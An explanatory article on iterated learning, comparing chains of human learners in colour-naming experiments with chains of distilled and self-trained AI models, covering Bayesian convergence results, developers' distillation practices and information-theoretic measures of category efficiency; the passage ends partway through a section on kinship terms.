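# How passing concepts from learner to learner changes them, in people and in distilled AI models

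## What it means for one learner to teach the next

Iterated learning is a process in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner who learned in the same way. Children learn a language from adults who once learned it from other adults, and songs, stories and stereotypes pass between people in much the same way. No learner sees everything the previous one knew, so each has to fill in the gaps, which changes what the next learner receives. Psychologists and linguists have studied the process with human volunteers and computer simulations. It is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers often train new models on text that older models generated.

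*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) describes an experiment in which volunteers at the University of California, Berkeley, learned made-up words for colours. Each participant saw a few colours on a screen, each with its word. With those examples still in view, the participant chose a word for each of 330 colours, without feedback. The experimenters then drew a new random set of colours, labelled them with the words this participant had chosen, and showed them to the next participant. They ran thirty such lines of 13 participants each. The first participant in each line learned from a division of the colours that the experimenters had set up, in most cases a random one. The words themselves changed at random from person to person, so only the grouping of the colours could pass down the line.

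A sequence of learners like this is called a chain, and each learner is one generation. The participants passed on a category system, which divides a set of things, here the 330 colours, among a set of labels. The experimenters allowed two to six labels per chain and showed six examples of each, so a participant saw 12 to 36 colours and had to guess the labels for the rest. This limit on examples is called the transmission bottleneck, which *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes, for language, as the limited number of examples from which each speaker must learn.

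Twelve examples leave 318 colours unseen, and with two labels there are 2³¹⁸ ways to complete the system (a 96-digit number), all of which fit the examples equally well. People favour some of these over others. Someone who sees the same word applied to a pale pink and a deep red, for example, will probably extend it to the shades between. Whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data is called an inductive bias. In people it may come from eyesight, memory or the languages they already speak. Artificial neural networks have such biases too, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation in which a chain of simple networks magnified a slight one. Under certain assumptions, a long enough chain ends up reflecting its learners' bias, regardless of where it started.

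Kirby, Griffiths and Smith gave the usual formal definition in 2014, and *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) repeats it. Two of its conditions matter for AI. The learner must acquire the behaviour by induction, or generalising from observed cases, which rules out plain copying. The individual the learner observes must also have acquired the behaviour "in the same way".

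### Models that learn from other models

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to put much of a large model's ability into a cheaper one, or to merge several specialised models.

The teacher's output can take several forms, which carry different amounts of information. Suppose a model has to name a blue-green colour. A hard answer gives only its best guess, "blue". Soft labels give the probability it assigns to each class, perhaps 55% blue, 40% green and 5% grey, from which a student can learn that the colour lies near a border. A language model can also write text, which the student trains on as it would on text by people. Like a hard answer, this text records only the token (a word or a piece of a word) that the teacher chose at each step, not the probabilities of the alternatives, though some of these can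 be estimated from frequencies in a large enough body of text.

Self-distillation is distillation between two models of the same architecture. Self-training is training a model on text or images that it, or an earlier version of it, produced.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, contains examples of most of these. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, used about 36 trillion tokens. For this phase, older Qwen2.5 models cleaned up text extracted from PDF documents and wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. Another model, QwQ-32B, then wrote worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the team threw out those with wrong final answers, heavy repetition or signs of guesswork. Later, the partly trained Qwen3 model generated reasoning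 examples for its own further training, which is self-training. The team distilled larger models into the smaller ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time that the full four-stage procedure would have needed.

A company can also use its competitors' models as teachers. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b supplied answers to mathematics and science questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a computer terminal in roughly 370,000 recorded conversations, models from MiniMax and Zhipu's GLM series carried out long web searches, and a version of Qwen3 wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases. NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist teachers of its own and distilled them into the final model. According to the Qwen documentation, Qwen2.5 had written text for Qwen3, so the chain of teaching runs across two companies, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 to Nemotron 3 Ultra.

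DeepSeek (2026) provides the clearest case of soft labels. For its V4 models the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single student on more than ten of them at once. The student minimises a weighted sum of its distances from the teachers:

L = w₁·D(S‖T₁) + w₂·D(S‖T₂) + …, where D(S‖T) = Σ S(y)·log[S(y)/T(y)]

Here S(y) is the probability the student gives to a possible next token y, T(y) is the probability a teacher gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The weights w reflect each specialist's importance. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and grows large when the student puts probability where the teacher puts almost none. The student writes the text and is trained toward the teachers' probabilities at every token. Earlier systems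 usually estimated D from only the token the student chose. DeepSeek used the full distribution because the single-token estimate gave noisy updates and often made training unstable.

Distillation has become a source of friction between governments. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). China's commerce ministry has said, in turn, that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). A ministry's remark about foreign competitors is weak evidence on its own, but NVIDIA's own account confirms it for at least one company.

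### The two chains side by side

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compare the two kinds of chain directly. In their self-training experiments, a language model replaces the participant, and its generated text replaces the labelled colours. They use the comparison to study model collapse, the loss of diversity or accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on model outputs. They call the match a structural correspondence and do not claim mathematical equivalence, which seems appropriate.

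| | Chain of people | Chain of models |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | A participant | A student model |
| Teaching material | Colours with the previous participant's words | A training set of the teacher's answers, probabilities or text |
| Bottleneck | 12 to 36 examples in the experiment by Xu and colleagues | 50,000 passages per generation, before any filtering, in the experiments by Guo and colleagues |
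| Source of inductive bias | Eyesight, memory, languages already spoken | Architecture, training procedure, pretraining |

The analogy between people and models is imperfect in several ways. The bottleneck is usually far wider for models, which Guo and colleagues expect to slow the effect of the bias but not remove it. Participants in the colour experiment could choose only one word, so their answers had no equivalent of soft labels. No one corrected the participants as they answered, whereas DeepSeek's student is corrected at every token.

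The teams also differed in how they selected what to pass on. Xu and colleagues used a random sample of answers, good or bad, while the Qwen and NVIDIA teams filtered what their teachers wrote. Filtering can remove changes that would otherwise reach the next learner. Some filters resemble communicative pressure, which is selection that keeps labels or sentences only if a receiver can use them to recover what was meant. Discarding wrong answers to mathematics problems is related but different, because a correct answer can still be hard to follow.

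Another condition is that the teacher learned in the same way as the student. DeepSeek's specialists learned from curated examples and from reinforcement learning (training by reward), and only the student learned from the specialists. This is one act of teaching, and a chain in the strict sense needs at least one more, as in the sequence from Qwen2.5 to Nemotron 3 Ultra. Even there, every model also learned from a great deal of human writing and from several teachers at once. Results from laboratory chains without this mixture of sources therefore apply to commercial training only with some caution.

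Pretraining is the biggest problem for the comparison. A language model has already been trained on a large share of what people have published before it learns from its teacher's examples, so its inductive bias includes many human conventions. The colour experiment has a milder version of this problem, because all its participants spoke English.

### Starting afresh or carrying the weights forward

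A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. When one generation of a model chain ends, the experimenter must decide which weights the next generation starts from. Write M₀ for the base model and Dₙ for the data that train generation n. A chain that restarts follows the rule

Mₙ = train(M₀, Dₙ),

while a chain that carries its weights forward follows

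Mₙ = train(Mₙ₋₁, Dₙ).

In both, Mₙ goes on to produce Dₙ₊₁.

Guo and colleagues restart from the same base model in all ten generations, so any change must have come through the data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, do the same in what they call a lineage, a chain of models in which each produces the training data for the next. This design is the closer match to the colour experiment, where each participant was new and had roughly the same human biases as the one before.

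Carrying the weights forward is more like one person repeatedly studying their own notes. The learner can retain things that the latest data leave out. Its bias also changes from one generation to the next, whereas the theory of iterated learning often assumes that all learners in a chain share one bias. It is hard to predict whether this makes a chain more or less stable, because both old knowledge and old mistakes persist in the weights. Experiments on chains that carry weights forward are therefore poor evidence about chains that don't, and vice versa.

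Developers do both, and also something else. When Qwen3 generated reasoning examples for its own further training, the weights carried over. The weights did not carry over between Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and these models did not share a base model either. Each developer trained a new network on a new mixture of data, so the bias changed with each generation.

### What "more human" could mean

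Such chains could plausibly move the concepts of AI models either towards human ones or away from them. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that when models learn repeatedly from generated content, the content slowly comes to suit the preferences of models rather than those of people. But models take many of their preferences from human text. If the bias that a chain magnifies is mostly a human one, the chain might remove a model's accidental quirks and leave categories that people would recognise.

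The answer also depends on the standard of comparison, and one standard is the category systems of human languages. In the World Colour Survey, researchers asked speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies to name the same 330 colours, and Xu and colleagues measured how far the systems from their chains were from those in the survey. Because almost any tidy division of the colours resembles a real language more than a random scatter does, they also shifted their final systems around the circle of hues. This moved the borders but left the systems just as tidy, and the match with the survey got worse. The systems had become more like those of human languages as well as more regular, though a chain's systems could easily become more regular without becoming more human-like.

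Another standard is human judgement of how alike two things are (similarity) or how good an example of its category something is (typicality). Most English speakers, for example, consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The World Colour Survey also collected typicality judgements, by asking speakers to point out the most representative colour for each term. A model could place every border between colour terms where people do and still choose a different colour as the best example of red.

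Another test is whether the same items are hard for models and people. A difficulty profile records which items people get wrong, disagree about or take a long time over. A model matches the profile if its errors and hesitations fall on the same items. Matching the profile can conflict with accuracy, because a model that never errs cannot share people's pattern of errors.

A student can meet one of these standards and not another, partly because of what the teaching material contains. Hard answers show where a category ends but only indirectly show how typical each member is. Soft labels grade each item, but the grades are the teacher's and may differ from people's. Suppose people split 60 to 40 over whether a certain colour is blue or green, and a teacher gives it 55% blue and 40% green. After several generations of hard answers, a student may call it blue with 99% confidence. Its category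 system still agrees with the majority of people, but its difficulty profile has moved away from theirs, because it is now almost certain about a colour that divides them.

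## Why chains drift towards what learners already expect

The colour chains came to resemble real languages even though most started from a random division. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves a theorem that explains how a chain can lose all trace of its starting point and come to reflect its learners' bias. The theorem is about languages, but the proof works for anything a learner infers from examples, including category systems.

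The learners in the theorem are idealised. They follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Each starts with a prior, which is an inductive bias written as a probability for each hypothesis before the learner sees any data. After seeing data d, the learner gives hypothesis h the probability

P(h|d) = P(d|h) · P(h) / P(d).

Here P(h) is the prior, and P(d|h) is the probability that someone who holds h would produce d. P(d) is the average of P(d|h) over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result, P(h|d), is the posterior.

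Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a hypothesis's prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting it.

The learner still has to choose a hypothesis, and how it chooses changes where the chain ends up. A sampler chooses at random in proportion to the posterior, so it adopts a language with a posterior of 80% four times out of five. A maximiser always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior.

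### The theorem and its proof

Each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, so the language it adopts depends only on that learner's language. This makes the sequence of languages a Markov chain. Such a chain can have a stationary distribution, in which the probability of each language stays the same from one step to the next. Griffiths and Kalish proved that when learners share a prior and each samples a language from its posterior, the stationary distribution is the prior.

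The proof is short. Suppose the current learner speaks each language h with its prior probability P(h). The probability that this learner produces data d is then

Σₕ P(d|h)·P(h) = P(d).

The next learner samples from the posterior, so it adopts language h′ with probability

Σ_d P(h′|d)·P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h′)·P(h′) = P(h′) · Σ_d P(d|h′) = P(h′).

The first step substitutes Bayes' rule, and P(d) cancels. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h′ add up to 1. So the next learner and every learner after that also speak each language with its prior probability.

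This proves that a chain at the prior stays there. To reach the prior from any starting point, the chain must also be able to move from any language to any other. If speakers never made errors and no two languages overlapped, every learner would identify the language perfectly and the first language would never change. A few errors or a little overlap usually prevents this. The first learner's data then enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

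A chain of samplers carries out Gibbs sampling, a procedure statisticians already used to draw random values from a complicated joint distribution of two quantities, such as data and hypotheses. The algorithm draws a hypothesis given the current data, then new data given that hypothesis, and repeats. Each learner in the chain carries out one round. Results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to iterated learning too, including the result that the distance to the endpoint shrinks geometrically.

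A single chain keeps switching between languages, but the probability that a generation speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability. Over a long time, the chain spends that share of its generations in the language. Griffiths and Kalish also showed that in a very large population, where everyone learns from a random member, the share of people speaking each language converges to the same values.

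### An example with two languages

Suppose every learner gives language A a prior of 0.7 and language B a prior of 0.3. A speaker of A writes the mark *a* 90% of the time and *b* otherwise, and a speaker of B does the reverse. Each learner sees a single mark written by the previous learner.

A learner who sees *a* gives language A a posterior of 0.7×0.9 / (0.7×0.9 + 0.3×0.1), or about 0.95. A learner who sees *b* gives it about 0.21. For samplers, the chances that the next learner speaks A are therefore

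- after a speaker of A: 0.9×0.95 + 0.1×0.21 ≈ 0.88
- after a speaker of B: 0.1×0.95 + 0.9×0.21 ≈ 0.28.

If p is the long-run probability of A, then p = 0.88p + 0.28(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7, the same as the prior. If the first speaker in a chain speaks B, the probability of A is 0.28 after one generation, then 0.45, 0.55 and 0.61 after the next three. Each generation closes about 40% of the remaining gap to 0.7.

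With these priors, a maximiser, by contrast, adopts A after seeing *a* and B after seeing *b*, because the probability of A after *b* is only 0.21. Each language then passes to the next learner 90% of the time, and the probability of A settles at 0.5. The preference for A has no effect because it is never strong enough to outweigh a mark.

With a prior of 0.95 for A, a learner who sees *b* still gives A a posterior of about 0.68. Every maximiser therefore adopts A whatever it sees, and the chain stays there permanently. This happens once the prior exceeds 0.9, the point at which the bias is exactly as strong as the evidence from one mark. Samplers with a prior of 0.95 would still speak B 5% of the time.

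### How a weak bias can have a strong effect

Suppose each learner sees two marks and the prior for A is again 0.7. When the marks agree, a maximiser follows them. When they differ, which happens 18% of the time whichever language the speaker uses, they cancel out and the maximiser always chooses A, which has the higher prior. A speaker of B is therefore followed by a speaker of A with probability 0.19, but a speaker of A is followed by a speaker of B with probability only 0.01. The chain spends 95% of its time in A, and would do so even if the prior for A were 0.51.

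In 2007, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths found this effect in a model of regular and irregular word forms. Kirby (2017) explains in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that some bias towards regularity had to exist, but its strength made no difference to the languages that emerged. The fewer examples each learner saw, the more regular the languages became.

*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) gives figures for an earlier version of the model, in which a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as a verb might take one of four endings. Of the 256 possible languages, four are completely regular, with every meaning in the same class. The prior made each of these only 1.7 times as probable as each completely irregular language, and the four together had 2.3% of the prior probability. In chains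 of maximisers, their share rose to 58% when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three.

No clear preference emerged when the prior favoured no language. When the team made some meanings more common than others, the common ones were irregular more often. A learner has to encounter an irregular form to learn it, and common forms are likely to appear even in a small sample. In English, too, the ten most common verbs are all irregular in the past tense.

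Maximisers can amplify a bias in any direction. Griffiths and Kalish simulated two kinds of language. In compositional languages, the parts of a signal correspond regularly to the parts of its meaning. The other languages paired signals and meanings arbitrarily. When the compositional languages together had half of the prior probability, maximisers who saw only one or two examples used only those languages. When the compositional languages had 1%, maximisers never adopted them.

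Transmission does not always magnify weak biases. The chain with one mark erased a fairly strong bias. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) also conclude in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* that weak biases can have strong effects, but that the relationship between learners' biases and the structure of languages is not straightforward.

A near-universal feature of languages implies a strong bias if people are closer to samplers, but a weak bias could be enough to produce it if they are closer to maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people often choose options in proportion to their probability, which favours sampling, but they leave the question open for language.

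### What a wider bottleneck changes

The proof for samplers works for any amount of data, so the width of the transmission bottleneck cannot affect their endpoint. It does affect how quickly they get there. These are the results for languages A and B with a prior of 0.7 for A:

| Marks each learner sees | Generations for samplers to cover half the distance to the endpoint | Samplers' long-run probability of A | Maximisers' long-run probability of A |
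|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 10 | about 320 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

With ten marks, learners almost always identify the previous speaker's language correctly, so the language rarely changes. The maximisers' figures depend on ties, where the marks split equally and the maximisers choose using the prior. An odd number of marks cannot split equally, so with three or five marks the maximisers would be back at 0.5.

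The theorem therefore gives the direction in which a chain moves, but not how far it moves in a few generations. Commercial chains of AI models are short so far and their training sets are enormous, so most of what a teacher passes on could survive several generations even if the students' biases opposed it. Rare concepts are a likely exception, because even a huge training set may contain only a few examples of them. The bottleneck is narrow for these concepts, so bias should show up in them first.

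### When learners differ

The theorem assumes that all learners share a prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains in which they don't. In one simulation, learners had to estimate how often speakers follow a grammatical rule. Half had a weak bias and expected the rule to apply 67% of the time, while the other half had a strong bias and expected 9%. Chains with only one type of learner settled at that type's expectation, as the theorem predicts. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the population's average expectation of 38% and closer to what the strongly biased learners expected.

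This happens because strongly biased learners need a lot of evidence to change their minds. They pass on roughly what they already expected, and weakly biased learners adapt to it. In the mixed chain, the weakly biased learners fell from 67% to 36%, while the strongly biased ones rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

A small minority of strongly biased learners can pull a chain towards what they expect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no bias and 5% were almost certain that the rule always applied. The chain followed the rule nearly 80% of the time, although the average prior expectation was only about 52%. When the learners were maximisers, nearly everyone followed the rule by the hundredth generation.

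A wider bottleneck made the imbalance worse, because weakly biased learners received more evidence from the strongly biased ones and moved further towards them. But when strongly biased learners on both sides were equally confident, their effects cancelled out and the average did not shift.

Before the 2016 Australian election, Navarro and colleagues also asked 320 Americans and Australians who would be prime minister afterwards, and gave each a suggestion from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. The four options included a retired Australian prime minister and a retired British one. The Americans took the friend's advice 60% of the time, while the Australians mostly chose the sitting prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, whatever the friend suggested. The team then built chains by using one person's recorded answer as the next person's advice. Turnbull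 became the most common answer once Australians made up 10 to 20% of a chain.

Here the stubborn minority was also better informed, so its influence improved the answers. A confident group that was wrong would have influenced them just as much.

### Trained networks as learners

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. Gradient descent is not exact Bayesian sampling, and it is unclear whether it more closely resembles the idealised learner that samples or the one that maximises. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret it as a form of maximising, but later experiments suggest that it can also look like sampling.

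Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities across a range of networks and datasets. The first was the chance that stochastic gradient descent, which trains on a small batch of data at a time, would arrive at a particular function (a complete rule from inputs to outputs). The second was an estimate of that function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is the chance that randomly chosen weights would produce the function, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities were closely correlated, and the posterior strongly favoured simple functions with low error. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found a similar match for two variants of gradient descent on a small logical task.

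The match is imperfect. Mingard found smaller differences that depended on training settings, and the 2018 paper mentions cases where the two methods may diverge. More importantly for distillation, this kind of sampling depends partly on each network's random starting weights. If every learner in a chain starts from the same pretrained model, that source of variation is gone, so repeated training runs should give more similar results. Such a chain probably behaves more like a chain of maximisers, though this is a conjecture. Ren and colleagues have since extended the Bayesian analysis to language models.

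The theorem's other assumptions also fit AI training poorly. Students are often smaller than their teachers, so they don't share the teachers' prior and may be unable to represent some of what the teachers know. Suppose a chain of samplers has settled at a 0.7 probability of language A, and the next learner's prior is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. With one mark per learner, the probability of A falls to 0.54, and a second such learner lowers it to 0.44. When every generation has a different architecture, the chain has no fixed endpoint, and the most recent students' biases have the most influence.

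Data from outside the chain also change the endpoint. Suppose each sampler, with the original prior of 0.7 for A, sees one mark from the previous learner and one from an outsider who always speaks B. The chain settles at about 0.32 for A instead of 0.7. Navarro and colleagues describe earlier work by Perfors and Navarro in which people use language to talk about things around them, and the endpoint depends on the structure of those things as well as on the prior. New human text in each generation's training data could have a similar anchoring effect.

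Learners must also know how the previous learner produced the data. Navarro and colleagues show what can happen otherwise by simulating a jury in which each juror sees the previous juror's vote. Every juror starts with a 60% belief in the plaintiff's case and treats the vote as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. But all the jurors heard the same trial, so they count the same evidence twice. The chain settles at 67% for the plaintiff instead of 60%, even though all the jurors share a prior and sample from their posteriors.

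Distillation on filtered answers can cause a similar mismatch, because the student's training data looks the same whether the teacher always writes clean answers or developers removed its poor ones.

### Learners who don't follow Bayes' rule

Part of the theorem's conclusion also holds for learners who do no Bayesian calculation. Navarro and colleagues simulated learners who sorted eight evenly spaced items into two categories. Each learner saw the labels of four items and classified the others by their similarity to those four. A single setting controlled how quickly similarity fell with distance. When similarity fell quickly, chains of identical learners ended with each category as one unbroken block, but when it fell slowly, the categories were barely tidier than random ones. The chains revealed a preference for unbroken blocks that no one had programmed in.

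Mixing learners with different settings affected two biases in the same task very differently. The average tidiness of the categories barely changed, but a preference for categories of unequal size spread to all the learners and almost erased the differences between them. This would have been hard to predict by studying each type of learner separately.

In *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017) ran experiments to measure how much variation people remove from what they observe. They measured variation as entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂p, where p is the share of each variant. Someone who hears two names for an object equally often observes 1 bit of variation. If that person then uses one of the names 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain.

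The 512 participants learned either names for objects or the colours of marbles drawn from containers, and tracked either one item or six. People removed more variation when they had more items to track and when the task involved words. Both factors affected how people took in the frequencies and how they responded, but only the changes at the response stage reduced variation. For models, this suggests that how a teacher generates its answers could matter as much as what it has learned.

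Ferdinand and colleagues then used these data to predict what would happen over several generations. They found no one-to-one match between the biases of individual learners and the regularity that would evolve. The theorem's prediction can hold up well when learners come closer to its assumptions, as Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) found when people learned mathematical functions in chains.

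A chain can also lose variety without any bias. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, describes a speaker who remembers a fixed number of past uses of competing words. Each time, the speaker copies one of those uses at random and replaces another with the copy. Chance alone eventually eliminates all words except one. If speakers sometimes produce the wrong word when copying, several words can coexist.

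Repeating chains with the same learners can help tell bias from chance. If the chains all end up with similar categories, a shared bias is the likely cause. If they all become simpler but in different ways, chance may explain most of the change.

### When a chain would become more human-like

When the learners are identical samplers, the chain's endpoint depends only on their prior. The chain would drift to that prior whether it began with a perfect copy of human categories or with noise. In the long run, a chain moves towards human concepts only if its learners' biases resemble human ones.

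How closely learners' biases must match people's depends on the type of learner. Samplers reproduce the whole prior, so their biases would have to match people's in both strength and direction. Maximisers may only need to rank the same category systems highest, because the strength of a preference often makes no difference. That is easier to achieve, but a system no human would use could then dominate the chain even if the learners prefer it only slightly.

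Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which is some reason for optimism, since people also tend to make systems more regular. But what counts as simple depends on how a learner represents the things it sorts. Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue light, and a straight boundary in that colour space could split a range of shades that people see as one colour. Pretraining on human text should help, but only experiments can show whether it helps enough.

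Many future chains will probably contain both people and models, as when people edit a model's writing and developers train the next model on the result. If the simulations by Navarro and colleagues apply to these chains, the side with the stronger biases will have more influence. A few people who insist on human categories could then keep a long chain close to those categories. A much larger group might have little effect if they accept whatever the model suggests.

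## How to measure whether categories are simple and useful

One common measure of simplicity is description length: the length, in bits, of the shortest complete description of a category system.

A language might have two words for a row of eight shades that runs from pale to dark. Listing the word for each shade takes eight bits, one per shade. If a single border separates the two words, the description only needs to give the border's position and which word comes first. Seven positions and two orders make 14 such systems, so four bits are enough to identify any of them.

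Learners can recover a system from few examples if it has a short description. A learner who expects a single border and sees different words on the third and fourth shades can work out the words for the other six. A learner with no expectations would still have 64 systems to choose from. More generally, k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ systems. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, about k examples are enough to identify the system. Random examples usually rule out less than half, but a short description still helps a system get through a narrow transmission bottleneck.

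This only works if the learner favours short descriptions. A Bayesian learner does so if its prior is

P(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h)),

where L(h) is the description length of system h and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a chain of identical samplers would spend half as long in a system whose description is one bit longer. *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* describes simulated learners whose preference for simple languages comes from a coding length of this kind. People seem to have a similar preference. Smith, Frank and colleagues, in *Simple kinship systems are more learnable*, found it for family terms in experiments with artificial languages.

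### Why the shortest description is not enough

The simplest system uses one word for everything. A single example is enough to learn it, but hearing the word tells a listener nothing about what the speaker means. *Quantifiers in Natural Language* contrasts this with a language that has a separate expression for every meaning, which would be fully informative but very hard to learn. If researchers measured only simplicity, a chain of learners whose language collapsed into a single word would get the best possible score.

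The Information Bottleneck (IB) formally describes the best possible trade-off between the two extremes. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applied it to colour words. In the paper's model, a speaker thinks of a colour and says a word, and a listener tries to recover what the speaker had in mind.

People cannot reliably tell very similar shades apart, so the speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred. A meaning m is a probability distribution over states of the world u, here the 330 colours of the World Colour Survey. Most of the probability falls on the intended colour and its close neighbours. The team modelled each meaning as a bell curve in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look.

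A category system is a rule q(w|m), which gives the probability that a speaker with meaning m uses word w. The rule allows for soft borders, where speakers sometimes use one word and sometimes another. Two quantities then describe the system:

- Complexity is I(M;W) = Σ p(m)·q(w|m)·log₂[q(w|m)/q(w)]. Here p(m) is how often speakers need to express meaning m, and q(w) is how often they use word w overall.
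- Accuracy is I(W;U), which is how much the word tells the listener about the state of the world.

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Accuracy also equals I(M;U) minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's meaning and the listener's best reconstruction of it. Accuracy can never exceed complexity, because the word depends on the state of the world only through the speaker's meaning.

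The best system is the one that minimises

F_β = I(M;W) − β·I(W;U).

The number β sets how many bits of complexity a bit of accuracy is worth. When β is 1 or less, nothing beats a single word. As β increases, the best system makes finer distinctions, until every colour has its own word. Plotting accuracy against complexity for the best systems gives a curve that no system can rise above. The distance of a system from this curve is its efficiency loss,

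ε = min over β of (F_β − F*_β)/β,

where F*_β is the lowest value that any system can reach for that β.

### An example with four colours

Suppose there are four equally likely colours. Colours 1 and 2 are similar, and so are 3 and 4. The speaker represents each colour by assigning a probability of 0.8 to that colour and 0.2 to the similar one. The language has two words, and each covers two colours. Its complexity is 1 bit, whichever colours share a word.

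If partners share a word, a listener who hears the word for 1 and 2 gives each a probability of 0.5. The listener's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the accuracy is 1 bit.

If colours 1 and 3 share a word instead, the listener has to average two very different ideas, (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2). The result is (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), which leaves an uncertainty of

−2·0.4·log₂0.4 − 2·0.1·log₂0.1 ≈ 1.72 bits.

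The accuracy is therefore only about 0.28 bits.

| System | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Efficiency loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} / {3,4} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,3} / {2,4} | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Four separate words | 2 | 1.28 | 0 |

Compared with {1,2}/{3,4}, four separate words add one bit of complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy. They have the lowest F of the systems in the table only when β is above about 3.6. The single word also has no efficiency loss, because its complexity and accuracy are both zero. A system with a low loss is therefore not necessarily useful, so researchers also have to look at its complexity or accuracy.

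Complexity in this sense differs from description length. Suppose two words each name a random half of 330 equally common colours. The complexity is still 1 bit, although a full description takes more than 300 bits. In the IB account, the scatter lowers accuracy rather than raising complexity, because similar colours often have different words. A learner who only prefers short descriptions would tidy up the scatter and so raise accuracy by accident. A rise in accuracy along a chain therefore does not by itself show that the learners have a bias towards being informative.

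### How real languages score

In the World Colour Survey, an average of 24 speakers per language named the 330 colours one at a time in a fixed random order, according to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*. Zaslavsky and colleagues used the naming data from all 110 languages and from American English and found that every language lay near the IB curve.

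They had no direct record of how often people need to talk about each colour, so they estimated p(m) from the naming data. This method could itself have made the languages look efficient. To check, they repeatedly estimated p(m) from four fifths of the languages and tested it on the rest. The languages left out had an average efficiency loss of 0.18 bits. The loss was 0.70 bits when they measured complexity by the number of common colour words, as an earlier theory did.

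A single number, β, accounts for much of the variation between languages. In *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) add that efficient systems, like real languages, often have soft borders and leave large regions of colour space without a consistent name. As β increases, new categories appear at certain points, much as in Berlin and Kay's older theory of how colour vocabularies grow.

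Any system of compact categories might be efficient, which could explain the match. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, tested this using convexity as a measure of compactness. A category is convex if it contains everything that lies between any two of its members. They shifted each language's colour system around the circle of hues to 39 other positions. Of the real systems, 93% were more efficient than all of their shifted versions, but only 13% were more convex than all of them. Imel and Zaslavsky also generated more than 970,000 perfectly convex colour systems, and many were far from the IB curve.

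An efficient category doesn't have to be convex either. Someone giving directions might want one word for "straight", forwards or backwards, and another for "turn", left or right. Each word covers two opposite directions and nothing in between, but can still be optimal if that is the distinction that matters.

### Beyond colour

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same communication model to names for artifacts and animals. Mollica et al. (2021) found near-optimal trade-offs in grammatical number, tense and evidentiality (the marking of how a speaker knows something). Categories also depend on what people need to talk about. Imel and Zaslavsky cite an earlier finding that languages in cold regions are less likely to use one word for both ice and snow.

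For kinship, Kemp and Regier (2012) used a measure closer to description length, counting the logical rules needed to define a system's terms from basic concepts. For example, "mother" can be defined as a female parent. They found that real kinship systems lie near the best trade-off between having few rules and having informative words.

Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, instead adapted the IB account to English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. People don't confuse their relatives as they confuse similar shades, so the team removed the blur from the speaker's meanings. They measured information loss L, which is how uncertain the listener remains about the intended relative, and proved that

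L = H(U) − C + (the listener's average error).

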